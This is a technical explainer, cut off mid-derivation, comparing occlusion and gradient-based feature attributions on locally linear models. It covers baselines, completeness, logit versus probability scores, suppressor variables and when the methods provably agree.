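# Occlusion and gradient attributions on locally linear models: when they agree, and what agreement shows

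## What occlusion and gradient methods compute

Feature attribution estimates how much each input to a model contributed to one of its outputs, such as how much each pixel contributed to the label "dog". Occlusion and gradients are two long-standing approaches for neural networks. To apply occlusion, a researcher replaces one feature with a neutral value, runs the model again and measures how much the output changed. Gradient methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which the software for training networks already computes. On a linear model, the two approaches give the same contributions. Neural networks are not linear overall, but many are linear within regions of their input space. Researchers can therefore state exactly when the two approaches should match, check whether a given network meets those conditions, and assess how much evidence a match provides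 about the model.

### Scores, features and contributions

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy model that predicts a person's total capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the model predicts 115,000 dollars. The two amounts are the features, and the prediction is the score. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that describes each feature's part in the score, and even this tiny model has two candidate lists.

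| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (dollars) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Slope (extra capital per extra dollar) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution, compared with investing nothing | 105,000 | 10,000 |

Investment 2 ranks far ahead by slope, while investment 1 ranks far ahead by contribution. Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. Slopes are useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, and contributions for explaining where the 115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, and much of the confusion in this area comes from comparing one kind with the other.

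### The four methods

The score at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ is $S(x)$. The baseline $b$ is an input whose values stand for the absence of each feature (zero dollars, in the example). The input $x_{[i \to b]}$ is $x$ with feature $i$ set to its baseline value $b_i$ and the other features unchanged.

Single-feature occlusion is the drop in the score when one feature goes to its baseline:

$$S(x) - S(x_{[i \to b]})$$

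Occlusion measures how much the score would drop if one feature alone were absent. Before the idea was used on deep networks, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) compared a classifier's prediction with its prediction when one feature is unknown. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) builds on their technique. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied occlusion to image networks by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Ancona and colleagues shrank the square to a single feature, set it to zero, and named the result Occlusion-1. On the photograph they tested, only the bigger squares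 gave a map that focused on the main subject.

The slope is the partial derivative of the score at the actual input:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Gradient methods compute the slope, which is how fast the score changes as a feature moves slightly from its current value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made slopes a standard tool for image classifiers. The paper starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. It then approximates a deep network near a given image by the first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the slopes. Its saliency maps show the absolute value of each pixel's slope (the largest across the colour channels), so they don't show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score.

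Gradient × input turns the slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline:

$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

With a zero baseline, the feature's distance from the baseline is its value, which is why the method is called gradient × input. The product is how much the feature would contribute to the score if the slope at the input stayed constant between the input and the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the method in 2016, initially to sharpen attribution maps.

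Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with an average of slopes:

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the formula credits each feature with the change in score caused by its own movement. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and noted that it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule in economics, which divides the cost of a project among its participants.

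Occlusion does not look much like the other contribution formulas, since it contains no derivative. But the fundamental theorem of calculus puts it in the same form, as Ancona and colleagues show for a zero baseline. For any baseline,

$$S(x) - S(x_{[i \to b]}) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i + \alpha(x_i - b_i)\big)\,d\alpha$$

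So occlusion also computes a distance times an average slope. The slope is averaged along the occlusion step, the straight path between one feature's baseline and its actual value, with the other features fixed.

| Method | Distance from baseline times… |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | the slope at the input |
| Single-feature occlusion | the average slope as this feature alone moves |
| Integrated Gradients | the average slope as all features move together |

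On the investment model the slopes are the same everywhere, so it makes no difference where one takes them.

### What each method costs

Occluding $N$ features one at a time takes $N$ forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), plus one on the original input. For a 100 × 100 image with one feature per pixel, that is 10,000 extra runs. A gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass for any number of features, because backpropagation computes the slopes of a single score for all of them at once. Multiplying the gradient by the input adds almost no computation.

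Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at every point sampled on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. Integrated Gradients therefore needs far less computation than occlusion on the image, but much more on a table with twelve columns, where occlusion needs only twelve extra runs. Occlusion's running time on large inputs is a big reason to use gradients in its place. Ancona and colleagues report that perturbation methods, which include occlusion, can take hours for a single image.

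### Choosing the baseline

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the user has to simulate its absence. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko suggested labelling the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow, or retraining the model without it, which is impractical for a deep network with thousands of input pixels. They also suggested averaging the prediction over the values the feature might take. Replacing the feature with a fixed baseline value instead takes little computation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the common baselines: zeros, the average input, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. For text, users also replace a word with a mask token.

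Zero is the usual baseline, but its meaning depends on data preparation. Ancona and colleagues scaled handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1, which makes a zero pixel mid-grey. Simonyan and colleagues trained on zero-centred images, so an all-zero input is the average training image. Whatever the baseline, each contribution formula contains the factor $x_i - b_i$, so a feature at its baseline value gets a contribution of zero. With a black baseline, all three methods assign zero to the black pixels of a black cat, even if the network relies on their being black.

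Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for object recognition, so that the attribution describes the input and not the baseline. They add that a low score isn't enough. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, artefacts of the altered photograph would leak into the attribution.

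The choice of baseline can change which features get credit. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the model is $S = x_1x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct for the comparison that their baseline sets up.

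### Completeness

An attribution is complete when its numbers add up to the score minus the score at the all-baseline input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i = S(x) - S(b)$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Integrated Gradients has this property on essentially all the networks in common use, up to the error in approximating the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the sum as a check on whether one has sampled enough points. Occlusion and gradient × input do not have it in general. For $S = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, setting either feature to zero wipes out the whole score, so occlusion gives each feature 1. The total is 2, although the score rose only from 0 to 1. Gradient × input gives 1 and 1 as well.

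Completeness lets users read attributions as shares of a total. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a full accounting of the change in the function's value. In a chemistry model, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction for one molecule and all other pairs −3%. Such figures would be meaningless if the contributions added up to twice the score. But completeness constrains only the sum, so it cannot show that the split between features is right. For the product model, 0.9 and 0.1 would be just as complete as ½ and ½. Occlusion's attributions overshoot the total, but they correctly measure the effect of removing each feature, since removing either one eliminates the whole score.

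### Logits and probabilities

A classifier with several classes has more than one candidate for the score. Its last layer produces a number $z_k$ for each class $k$, called the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the slopes of the two are related. After a little rearrangement their formula is

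$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The slope of a probability therefore depends on how the feature affects the class compared with the other classes. If a feature raises every logit at the same rate, the chosen logit may have a large slope while the probability has a slope of zero. The slope also depends on the network's confidence. With two classes and $p_c = 0.99$, the formula multiplies the difference between the logit slopes by 0.99 × 0.01, or about a hundredth, so the gradient is nearly zero where the network is most confident.

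Researchers differ on whether to use logits or probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods use logits but that the choice remains in dispute. The reason it gives for preferring probabilities is that subtracting the other classes' heatmaps removes regions that belong to those classes. Lerma and Lucas also lean towards probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

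*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) raises a more basic objection to logits. Adding the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, but it can change the slopes of each logit arbitrarily. Two networks that classify identically may therefore have quite different logit attributions. Occlusion has the same problem, because the occlusion of each logit changes by $g(x) - g(x_{[i \to b]})$. The ambiguity comes from using a single logit as the score, and using the difference between two logits instead removes it because $g$ cancels.

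A comparison of occlusion and gradients should apply both methods to the same output score. Zeiler and Fergus tracked a probability, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a logit, so anyone who copies each method from its original source will find disagreements caused by the different scores. The logit (or a difference of logits) is also the natural choice for studying linearity, because softmax is nonlinear and the probabilities are generally not locally linear even where the logits are.

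### Why a ReLU network is linear in patches

The straight pieces come from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Consider one unit with two features,

$$h = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

The unit is on where $2x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 1. There, $h$ equals $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$, with slope 2 in $x_1$ and slope −1 in $x_2$. Everywhere else the unit is off and both slopes are 0. The line $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$ divides the plane in two, and on each side $h$ is a linear function plus a constant.

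A network of such units behaves the same way, but with many more cuts. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero. The network is then a chain of weighted sums and constants, which is equivalent to a single linear function plus a constant. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values, is also linear once we fix which value is largest. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes one such function. The slopes can change abruptly at the boundary between regions.

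A score is locally linear at an input if it equals a linear function plus a constant in some neighbourhood of that input. The logits of a ReLU network are locally linear at almost every input. The exceptions are points on the boundaries between linear regions, where the slope may not exist and software assigns one by convention. Inside a region, the Taylor expansion of Simonyan and colleagues is exact, but in a network built from smooth curves such as the sigmoid it is normally only an approximation. The neighbourhood in which a ReLU network is linear may be narrower than the smallest change in brightness that an image file can record.

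### A point and a step

Sundararajan and colleagues give the simplest case in which this matters, a network with one feature and one ReLU:

$$S(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat after that, so it is locally linear at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, gradient × input and occlusion both give 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, where the slope is 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives 0, but occlusion gives 1 because setting the feature to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

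With two features the failure is easier to miss. The model $S = \min(x_1, x_2)$ is also a one-ReLU network, since it equals $x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline the methods give:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 1 | 1 |

The two gradient methods agree and their attributions are complete, so the problem shows only when $x_2$ is occluded. As $x_2$ falls from 3 to 0, the score stays at 1 until $x_2$ reaches 1, and then drops to 0. The average slope over that distance is ⅓, which multiplied by 3 gives a contribution of 1, but the slope at the input is 0. Occluding $x_1$ doesn't cause this discrepancy, because $x_1$ stays below $x_2$ and the slope never changes.

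A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour arbitrarily close to the input, while occlusion depends on the model's values at both ends of a step that may cross many linear regions. If the whole step lies in one region, the average slope over the step equals the slope at the input, so the two contributions must be equal. Local linearity at the input guarantees only that the model is linear over the first part of the step, which may be tiny.

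## Choosing what counts as the true attribution

To test an attribution method, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with. Linear models look like the obvious place to get one, because anyone can read their weights and redo their arithmetic. Take

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N + c$$

where each $w_i$ is a weight and $c$ is a constant. Even with the whole formula in view, there are several reasonable answers to how much feature $i$ matters, and a method that is right by one of them can be wrong by another.

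### Three answers from one formula

One candidate for the true attribution of feature $i$ is its weight $w_i$, which is the slope. Another is the product $w_ix_i$, the feature's term in the sum. A third is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, the difference between that term and its value at a chosen baseline $b$. With a zero baseline, the third equals the second.

In the investment model, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, the contributions were 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. (The original misprints the second as 1,000, but Ancona and colleagues give the total as 115,000.) These contributions are measured relative to someone who invests nothing. An adviser might instead compare the client with a typical customer, who puts 90,000 dollars into the first investment and 3,000 into the second.

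| Candidate | Investment 1 | Investment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $w_i$ | 1.05 | 10 |
| $w_ix_i$ | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, baseline = typical customer | 10,500 | −20,000 |

The model predicts 124,500 dollars for the typical customer, 9,500 more than for this client. The last row shows how each investment contributes to that gap. The client gains 10,500 by putting more than the typical customer into investment 1 and loses 20,000 by putting less into investment 2. So investment 2 has a positive contribution compared with investing nothing and a negative one compared with the typical customer, and both are correct.

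Changing a feature's units also changes its slope but not its contribution. If the adviser records $x_1$ in thousands of dollars, its weight becomes 1,050, and investment 1 now ranks first by slope as well. Its contribution is still 105,000, because the amount is now 100. Slopes can therefore be compared across features only when the features have comparable units. Contributions don't have this limitation, but they depend on where the scale puts its zero.

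### Moving the zero

On many scales zero is only a convention, whereas zero dollars means no investment. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand as $2T + 50$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C the prediction is 90, of which 40 comes from the temperature term. In kelvin the same model is $2T - 496.3$. At 293.15 K, the same temperature, the prediction is still 90 and the slope is still 2, but the temperature term is 586.3.

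Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made the same change to a neural network. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and cancelled it in the first layer, where each unit computes $w \cdot x + b_1$, by changing the bias $b_1$ to

$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

Every unit then receives the same value as before, so the two networks have the same weights, predictions and slopes. The test used a three-layer ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. In the original encoding, a black pixel is 0 and a white pixel is 1. Adding $m = -1$ to every pixel changes black to −1 and white to 0.

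The maps of raw slopes were identical for the two networks, but the maps from gradient × input and from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differed between them. One pixel with weight 2 in a linear model illustrates why. If the pixel is white, its product $w_ix_i$ is 2 in the first encoding and 0 in the second. If it is black, the product is 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The attribution therefore moves from the pen strokes to the background, even though the model's output for every image is unchanged.

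Kindermans and colleagues did not test occlusion, but the shift's effect on it is easy to derive. Setting a feature to zero in the shifted encoding is equivalent to setting it to $-m_i$ in the original, so occlusion now turns the pixel white instead of black. On a linear model, the shift changes both zero-baseline occlusion and gradient × input from $w_ix_i$ to $w_i(x_i + m_i)$. The two methods agree before and after the shift, so we cannot tell from their agreement that the baseline's meaning has changed.

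The discrepancy disappears if the baseline shifts with the data. Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline gave identical maps for both encodings, because the value for black shifted by the same constant as the pixels. The maps no longer matched when the researchers added a checkerboard instead of a constant. They had defined the black baseline as a uniform image set to the smallest pixel value in the dataset, and no uniform image corresponds to the old black one after a checkerboard shift. Adding the shift $m$ to the old baseline $b$ would have worked for any shift, since $(x + m) - (b + m) = x - b$.

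Kindermans and colleagues chose $m$ to make the product of slope and input equal to a picture of their choice, a hand-drawn cat, and limited $m$ to ±0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient × input then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, and so did Integrated Gradients with either baseline. A person looking at the map would notice the cat, but an equivalent distortion in an audio or language model might go unseen, as Kindermans and colleagues point out.

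Kindermans and colleagues conclude that these methods attribute incorrectly, and they propose that a reliable method should give the same answer before and after such a shift. Sarpong and Commey are more lenient about baseline dependence in general, counting it as a failure only if the researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the only possible attribution. The algebra supports their view on the digits, since the two maps use different baselines, black and white, and each is correct for its own baseline. But the experiment does show a practical danger, because a line of preprocessing code can change what zero means, and a researcher who reports only "a zero baseline" has not told the reader which comparison they made.

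### What axioms settle on a linear model

One can choose among the candidates by listing properties that any attribution should have and checking which candidates satisfy them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines three common properties. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. Sensitivity, as the paper defines it, requires zero attribution for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions.

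Together these leave only one answer on a linear model. By linearity, one can attribute the constant and each term $w_jx_j$ separately and add up the results. The constant depends on no feature, so by sensitivity every feature gets zero for it. The term $w_jx_j$ depends on feature $j$ alone, so the other features get zero and, by completeness, feature $j$ gets the whole change:

$$w_jx_j - w_jb_j = w_j(x_j - b_j)$$

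Completeness rules out the bare weights as an answer, since 1.05 and 10 do not add up to 115,000. But it is defined relative to a baseline, so a user who accepts all three axioms still has to choose between the person who invests nothing and the typical customer as that baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves call the axioms too restrictive. They prove that on a smooth model, any method that satisfies them equals the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method's response to small changes in the model is also bounded, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. Known weaknesses of gradient × input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector on images, might therefore affect every method that satisfies the axioms.

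Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds attributions up from very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. For two features that range from 0 to 1, one version of it gives feature 1 the model's output averaged over all values of feature 2. On a linear model this is

$$\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy = w_1x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2 + c$$

On a linear model, this attribution is the familiar contribution with a mid-range baseline plus the average prediction over the whole square, so it isn't really a fourth candidate. The average is $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2 + c$, and subtracting it from the first feature's attribution leaves $w_1(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Because the same average is added for both features, a first feature with zero weight still gets $\tfrac{1}{2}w_2 + c$. The choice of axioms matters much more when the model has interactions.

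### A feature unrelated to the target

Every candidate so far describes the model, but many users want to learn something about the world, such as which brain regions take part in a movement or which measurements are associated with a disease. These two aims can conflict even on a linear model that makes no errors.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. One sensor records the brain signal of interest, $z$, together with a disturbance, $\eta$, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor records only the disturbance:

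$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, but the second sensor's reading, $x_2$, contains none of the signal. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by letting the model subtract noise from another feature.

Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, so the input is (4, 3) and the score is 1. With a zero baseline, gradient × input gives 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. Occluding $x_2$ raises the score from 1 to 4, so occlusion also gives it −3. Both methods therefore assign the same large contribution to $x_2$, a feature that has nothing to do with the target.

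The suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose averages differ only in the first of two sensors, with noise that is correlated between the sensors. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, so ranking features by weight would put the uninformative sensor on top. The classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second.

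Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what popular methods do in a more general version of this problem. The target is −1 or 1 and appears only in $x_1$. Both features contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

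$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\rho\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to length 1. Whenever the noise is correlated, $w_2$ is not zero, and most methods credit the suppressor.

| Method | Result for the suppressor $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Slope | $w_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $w_2(x_2 - b_2)$ |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | $w_2x_2$ |
| Rise in squared error when $w_2$ is set to zero | $\alpha^2\rho^2s_1^2$ |
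| Rise in squared error when the values of $x_2$ are shuffled | $2\alpha^2\rho^2s_1^2$ |
| Pattern | 0 |

SHAP averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features being present or absent. The entry for Integrated Gradients corrects the paper's printed formula, which contains squared inputs. A linear model has a constant slope, so the integral equals the weight times the feature's distance from its baseline. Single-feature occlusion, which the paper does not list, gives the same expression.

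Two of the rows measure prediction error against the true labels, and $x_2$ gets credit in those too. A check that removes features and measures the drop in accuracy would therefore confirm that the suppressor is important, and in one sense it is, because the model predicts worse without it.

### The pattern method

Haufe and colleagues propose the pattern in the last row as a remedy. They distinguish backward models, which recover a signal from the measurements, from forward models, which describe how the signal shows up in each measurement. A classifier is a backward model, so its weights specify how to extract the signal, which may require using sensors that contain only noise. Finding where the signal is requires the forward model.

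For a linear model with a single score, the conversion needs only the covariance of each feature with the score:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, f)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

In the two-sensor example, the score is $f = z$. If $z$ and $\eta$ are independent, the covariance of $x_1 = z + \eta$ with the score is the variance of $z$, and that of $x_2 = \eta$ is zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in the first sensor. Brain-imaging researchers use the method for this purpose. For instance, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* interprets its prediction models through the covariance between each brain connection and the predicted score because the raw weights would be misleading.

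The pattern has a cost, which shows up in the classifier that Haufe and colleagues use for their two classes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives its weights as the inverse of the data's covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma$ again gives the pattern, which is just $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. The suppressor disappears because its average is the same in both classes. Everything specific to the classifier disappears too, so one can compute the pattern from the class averages without training a model.

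A pattern can also give nonzero values to features that the model ignores. If the example had a third sensor, $x_3 = z$, with a weight of zero, its covariance with the score would equal the variance of $z$, so the pattern would give it 1, the same as $x_1$. This is the right result for finding where the signal is, because $x_3$ contains it, but it is misleading for checking what the model depends on, because changing $x_3$ never changes a prediction. A pattern is also a single list of numbers for the whole dataset, so it cannot explain why the model gave a particular input its score.

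### True to the model or true to the data

An attribution is true to the model if it is correct about what the model computes, and true to the data if it is correct about which features are statistically related to the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish the set of features that influence the model from the set of features related to the target. In the two-sensor example, these sets are {1, 2} and {1}, respectively.

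They argue that the second set should limit what any method may mark as important, because people take importance to mean a relationship in the world. In their example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measurement, so sex affects its output. A doctor who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is associated with the disease or even causes it.

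The natural reply is that an explanation of a model should report sex, because the model uses it. If a hospital recorded a patient's sex wrongly, the diagnosis could change. An auditor checking whether the system relies on sex needs the same attribution that would mislead the doctor, and a method that gave sex zero attribution would hide the dependence. The doctor's mistake is to treat the attribution, which describes the model, as a fact about the disease.

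This reply is convincing for occlusion and gradient × input, which measure what the model does when its input changes. It does not justify publishing the resulting map as a list of disease markers. Wilming and colleagues present their criterion as preliminary, and it applies most clearly when the suppressor is exactly independent of the target. In the 2023 paper they accept that real suppressors may carry a little of the signal, and it is then unclear what the correct attribution should be. The choice of criterion also affects benchmarks, because counting only target-related features as correct will lower the scores of methods that correctly show a suppressor's effect on the model.

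Haufe and colleagues describe two uses of the same recordings that require different information. A surgeon deciding where to cut has to know which brain areas produce a function, and large weights on noise sensors could lead the surgeon to remove the wrong tissue. A brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient has to extract the signal as accurately as possible, which requires the noise sensors.

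Work on Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, is divided in the same way. One can simulate a feature's absence by replacing its value without regard to the other features, or by averaging over the values it tends to take given the observed values of the others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the first version credits only features the model uses, while the second accounts for correlations in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications to argue that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on what the user wants to know.

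But the second version does not reduce to the pattern. Suppose the input is again (4, 3) and $\eta$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. Replacing $x_2$ with its average value, 0, moves the score from 1 to 4, so the contribution of $x_2$ is −3. However, the resulting input, (4, 0), could never occur, because $z$ would have to be 4. When $x_1 = 4$, $x_2$ can only be 3 (if $z = 1$) or 5 (if $z = -1$). The first has a probability of about 88%, so the average score over these two values is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, and the contribution of $x_2$ becomes 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

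| How one measures the part of $x_2$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace it with its average | −3 |
| Average over values that fit $x_1 = 4$ | 0.24 |
| Covariance with the score (pattern) | 0 |

The last two both use the data but measure different relationships. On its own, $x_2$ is unrelated to the target, so the pattern is zero. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ becomes informative because it shows how much of the 4 is noise. Here, knowing $x_2$ determines that $z$ is 1, which raises the expected score. "True to the data" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the feature is considered alone or given the others.

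### Stating the target before computing anything

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. Its first four items ask for the model and score, the features, the baseline, and the meaning of a feature's absence. They are most useful before the computation, when the results can't yet influence the choice. With the distinctions above, they lead to a short procedure:

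1. Write down the question in ordinary words, and say whether it is about the model or about the data. If it is about the data, occlusion and gradients on the trained model are the wrong tools to start with.
2. Name the score and the features, with their units. Say whether the sign matters.
3. Choose between slopes and contributions. A comparison of occlusion with gradients needs contributions.
4. Describe the baseline as a real input, such as a black image or a typical customer, and then convert it into the numbers that the model receives after preprocessing.
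5. Say what happens to the other features when one is absent. Single-feature occlusion holds them at their actual values.
6. Work out the correct answer by hand for a small linear model, and check that the software returns it.

For the investment model, the true attribution for each investment is defined as its signed contribution, in dollars, to the capital that the model predicts for this client, compared with investing nothing in it and holding the other investment fixed.

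## When the two methods must agree

If the target is a signed contribution measured from a stated baseline, each feature of a linear model has exactly one correct attribution, $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Occlusion, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all return it. The algebra that proves this also gives the exact difference between the methods on a nonlinear model. It also shows that occlusion and gradient × input agree at every input of some models that are far from linear.

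### The proof on a linear model

Let the score be $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N + c$. Occlusion subtracts two scores that differ only in feature $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) - f(x_{[i \to b]}) &= \Big(w_ix_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_jx_j + c\Big) - \Big(w_ib_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_jx_j + c\Big) \\
&= w_ix_i - w_ib_i \\
&= w_i(x_i - b_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

The constant and the other features' terms cancel. For gradient × input, only the term $w_ix_i$ contains $x_i$, so the slope is $w_i$ at every input:

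$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = (x_i - b_i)\,w_i$$

Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a line, and the average of a constant is that constant:

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 w_i\,d\alpha = (x_i - b_i)\,w_i$$

As an example, take $f = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 4$ with the input (3, 2, −4) and the baseline (1, 0, 0). The score is 2 at the input and 6 at the baseline.

| Feature | Slope | Distance from baseline | Slope × distance | Score after occlusion | Occlusion |
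|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 − (−2) = 4 |
| $x_2$ | −3 | 2 | −6 | 8 | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | −4 | −2 | 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

The contributions add up to −4, which is the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

Ancona and colleagues add that the argument still holds for a model that is linear only on the inputs of its task, but the linear formula must also hold on the altered inputs that the two methods use. Occlusion runs the model on inputs such as a photograph with one pixel set to zero, and Integrated Gradients uses a line of altered inputs. A model could be linear on every photograph in a dataset and nonlinear on the altered copies.

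### Occlusion as an average slope

On a nonlinear model, it helps to look at one feature at a time. Hold every feature except $i$ at its actual value, and let $g(t)$ be the score when feature $i$ has the value $t$. Occlusion is then $g(x_i) - g(b_i)$. Write $d = x_i - b_i$ for the distance from the baseline. Substituting $t = b_i + \alpha d$ in the integral of the slope gives the average-slope formula for occlusion:

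$$g(x_i) - g(b_i) = \int_{b_i}^{x_i} g'(t)\,dt = d\int_0^1 g'(b_i + \alpha d)\,d\alpha$$

The formula also holds for a ReLU network. In that case $g$ is continuous and consists of straight segments with a finite number of corners, where the slope is undefined, and these isolated points do not affect the integral.

Gradient × input is $d\,g'(x_i)$, so

$$\text{occlusion} - \text{gradient × input} = d\,\big(\text{average slope over the step} - \text{slope at the input}\big)$$

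The two methods agree on a feature exactly when the feature is at its baseline or the average slope from the baseline to the input equals the slope at the input. A constant slope is sufficient but not necessary. For example, with a baseline of 0, the slope of $g(t) = t^3 - 2t^2$ falls from 0 at $t = 0$ to −4/3 at $t = 2/3$, then rises to −1 at $t = 1$. The average slope from 0 to 1 is also −1, so both methods give −1 at $t = 1$. At $t = 2$, however, occlusion gives 0 and gradient × input gives 8.

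### How curvature creates the gap

If $g$ has a second derivative, one can say more about the size of the difference. Taylor's theorem expresses the score at the baseline in terms of the slope at the input:

$$g(b_i) = g(x_i) - d\,g'(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 g''(t^*)$$

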